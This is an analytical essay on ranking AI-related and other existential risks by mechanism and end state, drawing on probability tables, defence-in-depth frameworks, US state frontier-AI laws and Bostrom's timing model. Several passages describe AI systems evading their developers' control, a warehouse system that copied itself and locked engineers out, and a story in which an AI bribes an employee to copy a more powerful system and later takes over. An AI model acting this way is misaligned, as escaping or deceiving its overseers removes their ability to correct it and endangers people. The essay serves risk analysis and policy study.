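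The pandemic never ranks first. It has a 6% probability, and humanity recovers in 5.1 of those 6 percentage points, but it could still kill an enormous number of people. Suppose that pandemics short of extinction kill 20% of people on average, that takeovers short of extinction kill 35% (Greenblatt's figure), and that gradual loss of influence kills nobody unless it ends in extinction. Expected deaths are then about 5.1% of the world's population from takeovers, 1.4% from pandemics and 0.24% from gradual loss of influence, even though gradual loss of influence is the most frequent mechanism.

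The literature review *Extinction of the human species* similarly argues that real pandemics and nuclear wars are well worth preventing because of their likelihood and the scale of the damage, though it is unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction. It adds that a civilisation that deals well with these threats would be better placed to respond to an extinction-level one.

Some of these rankings are also much more secure than others. Takeover causes about eight times as much extinction as the pandemic, so fairly large errors in the estimates wouldn't change their order. But if 55% of gradual losses of influence were permanent instead of 48%, that mechanism would produce 6.6% permanent disempowerment, more than takeover does.

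The choice of ranking affects which safeguards get funded. Suppose two programmes cost the same, and one halves the chance of an engineered pandemic while the other halves the chance of a gradual loss of influence. The pandemic programme reduces the probability of extinction slightly more (0.15 percentage points against 0.12), but the other reduces the probability of permanent loss of any kind far more (3 points against 0.45). Even if two governments agree on every number in the table, one that cares only about extinction should buy the first programme, and one that cares equally about extinction and permanent disempowerment should buy the second.

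### Worst case against typical case

Suppose a minister reads two briefings. One describes an engineered pandemic that kills everyone, and the other describes a country that relies too much on AI systems, notices the problem and takes its decisions back. If the minister judges the pandemic far worse, they are comparing one mechanism's worst case with the other's typical case. In the joint table, only 5% of pandemics end in extinction, while half of all gradual losses of influence end in recovery.

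The same thing can happen by accident when a classification gives each mechanism one example ending. Chin's example of sudden loss of control ends in extinction, while the example of a CBRN weapon stops at mass deaths, so the first looks worse partly because Chin traced that scenario further.

Comparing worst cases with worst cases is fairer but not very informative, because all three mechanisms in the joint table can end in extinction. Comparing typical cases separates them a little better, since most takeovers end in permanent disempowerment and most pandemics end in recovery. But recovery is also the most common ending for gradual loss of influence, by only 50% to 48%, so this comparison groups it with pandemics, which end in recovery 85% of the time.

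Comparing whole rows is better. If that's too much for a briefing, the writer can at least state how often the described ending follows the mechanism. "A pandemic that kills everyone, which we expect in one pandemic out of twenty" would have been enough to warn the minister.

### Three layers of defence

People can judge how much a catastrophe matters from its end state, but not how to stop it. Two catastrophes that both end in human extinction might have needed completely different safeguards. The mechanism and the failure that set it off show where people could have prevented the catastrophe. The path from the mechanism to the end state shows where they could still have intervened after prevention failed.

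*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. The paper classifies each extinction risk three times, once for each layer it gets through.

| Layer | What they classify by | Classes |
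|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Origin: how does the damage start? | Natural; unseen, accident or malicious (few people); latent, commons or conflict (many people) |
| Response | Scaling: how does it become global? | Large, leverage or cascading |
| Resilience | Endgame: how does it reach everyone? | Ubiquity, vector or agency (direct); habitat or capability (indirect) |

The origins depend on how many people it takes to cause the harm and on what they know and intend. If a few people cause a harm they didn't foresee, the risk is unseen. If they knew it was possible but didn't want it, it's an accident, and if they wanted it, it's malicious. When very large groups cause the harm, the same three states of mind give latent risks, such as widespread use of asbestos before anyone knew it was harmful; commons risks, in which people know about the damage and carry on; and conflict.

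A large risk, such as an asteroid strike, is global almost at once. A leverage risk, such as a nuclear war launched by a handful of people, grows in a few big steps. A cascading risk, such as an epidemic, grows in many smaller steps and usually gives people more chances to intervene.

In the endgame, a ubiquity risk is present everywhere people could be, a vector risk travels with people, and an agency risk involves somebody who deliberately tries to reach everyone. Habitat risks ruin the environment people need, and capability risks remove an ability society needs for long-term survival.

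Two nuclear war scenarios show why one label isn't enough. In the first, a faulty warning system leads a country to launch its missiles, and humanity dies out in the nuclear winter. This is an accident that grows by leverage and ends as a habitat risk. In the second, a conventional war escalates to nuclear weapons. Some people survive but never rebuild, and a later disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided kills them. This is a conflict that grows by leverage and ends as a capability risk.

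"Nuclear war" describes both scenarios. Better warning systems would help against the first and diplomacy against the second. Survivors of the first need food they can produce in the cold and dark, while survivors of the second need to keep the knowledge and tools to rebuild. Only the middle stage is the same, so safeguards around the launch of nuclear weapons would help in both cases.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also describe an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly and kills everyone to protect its objectives, which they classify as an unseen risk with leverage and an agency endgame. "Unseen" was reasonable in 2020, when they knew of no machine learning algorithm that could behave this way. Now that researchers and lawmakers discuss takeover openly, "accident" arguably fits better, because people foresee the harm and don't want it. Changing the label would shift the emphasis from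 looking for unknown dangers to building fail-safes against a known one.

Gradual loss of influence fits the first two of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' classifications but not the third. In the first, it is a commons risk if people see where things are going and can't coordinate to stop it, and a latent risk if they don't see it. In the second, it is a cascading risk. The third classifies endgames, and none of its classes applies if everybody survives, because outcomes other than extinction are outside the paper's scope. The closest class is capability risk, but that must still lead to extinction.

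Resilience against extinction differs from resilience against disempowerment. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand a global catastrophe, finds that geographic isolation and self-sufficiency in food are among the factors that help most often. Australia does well across the widest range of disasters, though no place withstands them all. An island that grows its own food might survive a pandemic, but its isolation would do little to help humanity regain influence over a world economy run by machines.

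### Which layer to strengthen

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given risk causes extinction as

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction. Each of the last two assumes that the earlier step has happened.

The pandemic row of the joint table illustrates this. Suppose there is a 24% chance that somebody releases a dangerous engineered pathogen, a 25% chance that the outbreak then becomes a global pandemic, and a 5% chance that a global pandemic kills everyone. Multiplying these gives the table's 6% chance of a pandemic (0.24 × 0.25) and 0.3% chance of extinction (0.06 × 0.05).

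Halving any of the three numbers cuts the extinction risk to 0.15%, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise people to ask which number they can halve most often. But equal absolute reductions have very different effects. Reducing c by 4 percentage points lowers the extinction risk only to 0.25%, while reducing e by 4 points lowers it to 0.06%. Some numbers are also hard to change. For example, any catastrophe caused by a large asteroid would almost certainly be global, so money for the response would do more good if spent on detection or food supplies.

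These three halvings reduce extinction risk equally, but they don't prevent the same number of deaths. Halving c or g also halves the number of pandemics, including those that humanity recovers from, while halving e only changes how the worst of them end. If pandemics short of extinction kill 20% of people, halving c or g prevents about six times as many expected deaths as halving e (0.72% of the world's population against 0.12%). Someone who plans using only the extinction column would miss this difference.

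A recoverable disaster can also make the next one worse. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. The airport was congested with traffic diverted by an attack on another airport, so planes could no longer taxi and take off on separate routes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that two global catastrophes in quick succession could cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone.

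They conclude that a large enough budget should usually cover all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer eventually run out. They don't work out how to divide money between different risks, and they set aside how the layers can help or hinder each other. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the search for a treatment.

Gruetzemacher describes a case where one layer helps another. Stopping an AI system that has escaped human control might require officials to shut down networks or power supplies, which could itself kill people. Officials are more likely to give the order in time if they know that food and medicine will keep arriving. Emergency food supplies, a resilience measure in a pandemic, make the response possible here. Gruetzemacher argues that they might also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, since it would be less sure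 of success. Deterrence depends on the system weighing its chances in roughly that way.

### What three state laws catch and miss

Lawmakers also have to choose a basis for classification. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which they define as broadly capable AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws define "catastrophic risk" by combining a list of mechanisms with a damage threshold, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical to the other two.

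California's SB 53, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, sets the pattern. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
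- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The first two entries are mechanisms, the third is loss of control as a process, and the threshold measures severity. The definition does not cover end states or whether people can recover, so a leak that injures 60 people and a pandemic that kills everyone belong to the same category.

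| Event | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a pathogen that kills 60 people | Yes |
| The same pathogen kills everyone | Yes, in the same category |
| A model escapes its operators' control and destroys $5 billion of equipment in one attack | Yes |
| Criminals closely direct a model through a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage | Probably not, because people are supervising it |
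| Army officers use obedient AI systems to seize power, and thousands die | Probably not, unless the systems help with a listed weapon |
| Misaligned AI systems take over without killing anyone | Only if one incident costs more than $1 billion in property |
| A hundred unconnected accidents kill one person each | No, because no single incident is large enough |
| People hand over decisions for thirty years and can't take them back | No |

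The definition surprisingly omits the criminals' cyberattack, even though the legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking as a concern. A court might still include it by deciding that a criminal who only checks in occasionally isn't providing meaningful oversight. The coup falls outside the definition for much the same reason, since the systems do exactly what the officers tell them. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which could include using AI to entrench itself by legal means.

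The last event fails every part of the test because nobody can point to a single incident, the models don't commit a crime or evade anyone, and there may be no deaths or property damage. It is the most frequent mechanism in the joint table and the second-largest source of permanent disempowerment there.

The laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", most of which involve harm that has already happened. But a developer must also report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls, even if no harm results, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The warehouse system described earlier, which copied itself and locked the engineers out for an hour, probably wouldn't count, because it defied its user, the warehouse company, rather than its developer, and nobody got hurt.

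California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allow 72 hours. When influence is lost slowly, there is no particular day from which to count either deadline.

Illinois goes furthest on enforcement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state to require independent safety audits. But the auditors check whether a developer has complied with its duties, and the safety duties concern catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A clean audit would therefore provide no evidence about gradual disempowerment.

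This design makes sense because a court can count deaths and dollars but could hardly establish that humanity's loss of influence is permanent. The duties also fall on individual developers, who can control their models' behavior much more easily than society's dependence on AI. The gap becomes a problem if people treat the legal definition as a complete list of the ways AI could be catastrophic.

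The three states also differ in how easily they might notice the gap. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not that of "catastrophic risk". In New York and Illinois, agencies must publish regular reports that can recommend changes to any part of the law. Congress might limit those changes. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, although one of the bill's sponsors wants stricter state laws to survive.

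### Company thresholds

The state laws leave much of the detail to the companies. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These thresholds apply at an earlier point in the chain of harm than the legal definition does, because a company can test what a model can do before anyone uses it to cause harm.

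Chin describes the same approach in AI companies' existing safety frameworks, which generally assess particular capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour as the areas of consensus. A model with extensive knowledge of biology might help to cure a disease or to cause one, so crossing a capability threshold shows that a mechanism of harm has become possible, but not which end state would follow.

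Limiting access to a dangerous capability is a sensible step for a developer because it works against every end state at once, but it covers only mechanisms that depend on such a capability. Gradual loss of influence could come from models that are merely cheap, obedient and good at office work, and these models might pass every safety test for CBRN, cyber and autonomy.

If thresholds of this kind perfectly covered the takeover and pandemic rows of the joint table, they would address 92% of the extinction risk (2.8 of 3.04 points) but only 62% of the total risk of permanent loss (9.9 of 15.9). A company that reports only extinction risk could fairly claim to be monitoring nearly all the risk.

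More capability tests wouldn't close that gap, because the danger lies in how many people and institutions use the models and what they give up by doing so. For risks that build up through interactions like these, Chin recommends that regulators look at the structures and dependencies that prevent harm. For example, a regulator might check whether a hospital or a tax office could run for a month without its AI systems.

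## When is it enough to classify by mechanism or by end state alone?

Classifying by mechanism or by end state alone is enough when adding the other wouldn't change any decision. Some people who have thought hard about AI takeover think this is true even for takeover, and there are other reasonable arguments for using only one.

### Does the death toll change anyone's plans?

Greenblatt estimated how many people an AI takeover would kill, but in his notes for Redwood Research he says that, on typical worldviews, whether you expect it to kill 25% of people or 90% probably shouldn't change your actions much. Even if people survived, they would have lost their power, and the future would probably be much less good.

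Christiano gives two reasons in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He finds the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. He also cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, not just about whether people die. Soares agrees that the fate of any survivors matters little compared with the loss of the rest of the universe.

Suppose that 10 trillion people could live good lives in the long-run future if humanity kept control, and that a takeover would prevent nearly all of those lives. A takeover that killed 90% of today's 8 billion people instead of 25% would kill 5.2 billion more people, which adds only about 0.05% to the loss. Someone who counts future lives as much as present ones can therefore record the chance of a takeover and skip the end state.

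The answer can be very different for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows from that view. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it went well, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

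(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any x below about 97%. Bostrom points out that x is the chance of extinction. The tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could be even higher, because a misaligned system might not kill everyone. He adds in a footnote that x could also stand for the expected share of people who die.

His next model asks how long to wait. Safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. The best delay is

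t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk from launching today, r is the rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a takeover if somebody launches today, and safety work cuts that chance by 10% a year. Under the approach in Bostrom's footnote, p₀ is then 50% multiplied by the share of people a takeover would kill. This assumes that survivors of a takeover also get 1,400 years. A less generous assumption is that they get only the 40 years they would have had anyway.

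| Share of people a takeover kills | Best delay if survivors get 1,400 years | Best delay if survivors get 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 9.2 years |
| 50% | 2.8 years | 9.2 years |
| 90% | 8.4 years | 9.3 years |

If survivors of a takeover get 1,400-year lives, whether the death toll is 25% or 90% determines whether to launch today or wait more than eight years, though Greenblatt thinks that gap shouldn't alter your actions much. If survivors get only 40 years, the death toll hardly matters, because 40 years is nearly as bad as nothing when the alternative is 1,400. So even a person who cares only about people alive today needs to know what life after a takeover would be like, as well as how many people would die.

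Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds this focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. His earlier work helped to found longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the far future. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper as showing that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

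Each ethical view therefore needs only a fairly simple classification. On the long-run view, it has to record whether the loss is permanent, while on the present-people view it has to record how many years of life people lose. The present-people view gives extinction no special status. In Bostrom's simple model, killing half of humanity for certain is exactly as bad as a 50% chance of killing everybody. Anyone who cares about both present and future people, or who writes for readers who disagree about which view is right, has to report both permanence and years of life lost.

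Christiano's first reason doesn't depend on the far future, and it is a good reason to work on AI risk. It is less useful for deciding whether to build superintelligence, because that decision also involves benefits to weigh against the risk. Bostrom compares the choice to heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without it. That patient would care whether the risk of dying in surgery was 10% or 90%.

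Greenblatt also mentions that deaths from failed takeover attempts matter to his own view. Such attempts could kill many people, for example through a pandemic, and some measures could reduce those deaths without preventing a takeover in the long run. An analyst who recorded only the chance of takeover would see no value in these measures.

Honesty towards people with other priorities also matters. The commenter who told Soares that most people worry more about their families than about distant galaxies compared the case to climate activism, where activists shouldn't say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares guessed that most people would find on reflection that they care about more than pleasant lives for themselves and their families. He may be right, but people can't weigh death against a future in which they have no power if nobody tells them which one to expect.

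### When the ending seems settled

Classifying by mechanism is enough when a mechanism nearly always leads to the same end state. A cyberattack on a single bank won't decide the fate of humanity, so there is no need to list its possible end states. At the other extreme of severity, Soares says an indifferent AI that took over would kill us. He calls the explanation "overdetermined" because the AI would have more than one sufficient reason.

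Well-informed people disagree widely about how takeovers would end. Soares and Yudkowsky are nearly certain that everyone would die. Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%, and Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. If a takeover has a 10% chance of happening, the risk of extinction from takeover could be anywhere from 2.5% to almost 10%.

One reader of the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* had thought that literally everyone dying made up more than 90% of the possible outcomes from unaligned AI, but after seeing the comments was "distinctly confused" about what P(doom) meant. Neither Soares nor Christiano claimed to have thought much about the question, and both said it made little difference to their priorities, so the discussion is a poor basis for treating the end state as settled.

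A simple check is to assign every case of a mechanism to its most common end state and see how much the totals change. In the invented joint table, counting every pandemic as a recovery removes 0.9 of the 15.9 percentage points of permanent loss, which is probably tolerable, although it also removes a tenth of the extinction risk. Counting every takeover as an extinction raises the extinction risk from 3.04% to 10.54%, which is clearly too large an error.

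### Too many numbers

Classifying by three mechanisms alone requires three probabilities. Adding four possible end states for each mechanism requires nine more, since the four shares for each mechanism must add up to 100% and the last can be calculated from the other three. Nobody has good evidence for most of those 12 numbers. A figure such as 5.76% also looks like a measurement, and readers may remember it but forget that its inputs were guesses.

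This is a drawback, but leaving the numbers out doesn't remove the assumptions. Someone who says "there's a 10% chance of takeover, so there's a 10% chance we all die" has assumed that every takeover would end in extinction. That assumption would be much easier to challenge if it were written down.

Analysts can state their assumptions without pretending to be precise. If they have no idea how takeovers end, a 10% chance of takeover gives a 0% to 10% chance of extinction by that route. If they think between 10% and 60% of takeovers would kill everyone, the range is 1% to 6%. Words such as "usually" and "hardly ever" may also be enough.

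It can also help to find the point where the decision changes. Bostrom shows the best delay for starting risks from 1% to 99%, including some that he says may be unrealistic. In the example above, if survivors get 1,400 years, waiting is worthwhile only when a takeover would kill more than about 37% of people. Someone unsure whether the figure is 50% or 70% can still conclude that some delay is better than none.

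If the plausible range is so wide that it supports every option, the objection holds, and the analyst should say so and report only the mechanism.

### Different jobs

Regulators and engineers can often act only on mechanisms. An engineer can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but not whether civilisation would rebuild after a pandemic. Critch and Tsimerman similarly say that their five kinds of omnicide warrant different preventive measures, even though all five kill everyone or nearly everyone.

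Classifying by mechanism alone is enough for people whose safeguards act before the possible outcomes diverge. A team that stops a model from helping with pathogens can do its job without knowing how many of the pandemics it prevents would have been recoverable. An official who divides money between that team and one working on dependence on AI needs that information.

One argument for classifying by outcome alone is that forecasters can score only outcomes. This approach also avoids disputes about which cause to blame when a war, a pathogen and an AI system all contributed. It is also right for people who prepare for damage whatever its source. A city that stores food needs to know how long deliveries might stop, and the cause matters much less.

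Forecasters can score more than outcomes, and the permanent end states are the hardest outcomes to score. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so a forecaster who always predicts survival can never be shown wrong. Permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment are almost as hard to score, because people living through them couldn't be sure that the loss was permanent.

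Forecasters can score predictions about deaths by a given date and about the early steps of a mechanism. For example, "Will AI agents break into an outside organisation's systems without authorisation this year?" has a clear answer, which was yes in 2026. These early steps may be the only part of an extinction forecast that forecasters can correct from evidence in time to be useful, so those who care about extinction have good reason to track mechanisms too.

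### Answering "But how?"

Somebody who asks how AI could possibly kill everyone probably wants a story rather than a table of probabilities, and Critch and Tsimerman wrote their stories for people who ask this. They think that preventing omnicide requires some common knowledge that it is plausible, and that a person who raises it can seem "fantastical or aberrant". They also hope the stories will build public support for preventive measures, because large institutions sometimes need that support before they can act.

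A story that joins a mechanism to an end state suits this purpose well. It can show that a route exists and that no step is obviously impossible, and it lets readers look for points where someone could have intervened. In the story about AI systems, a robotics company supplies a social media AI with drones and humanoid robots as a publicity stunt. The AI then uses a robot carrying a bag of cash to bribe and frighten an employee into copying a more powerful system. Stricter rules on who can control robots, or better security at the AI company, might have stopped the AI at that point.

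A story can't show how likely any of this is. Each added detail makes the events easier to picture but less probable. A story also can't show that the ending had to follow from the mechanism. After the war in the same story, the survivors lead pleasant and entertaining lives under AI rule, and many of them fall in love with AI systems that are there to placate them. The extermination comes only later. If the story stopped one paragraph earlier, the same theft, seizure of power and war would end in the comfortable disempowerment that Matthew Barnett considers acceptable.

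Some people survive in three of the other four stories, and some may survive in the one about terrorists, which ends with "most or all" people dead. A sceptic who had asked about extinction could fairly reply that the stories don't explain what happens to the survivors.

Another risk of telling only one story is that people who reject its mechanism may think they have refuted the end state. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* noticed that many people get stuck on whether even a superintelligence could build the advanced nanotechnology that some scenarios rely on, and suggested telling them instead that an AI could exploit the biases in human thinking. Critch and Tsimerman guard against this mistake by offering five routes to much the same end.

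The opposite mistake is to think that the mechanism guarantees the ending. A writer can guard against it by giving one story two endings, one in which the AI systems keep looking after the people they conquered and one in which they don't.
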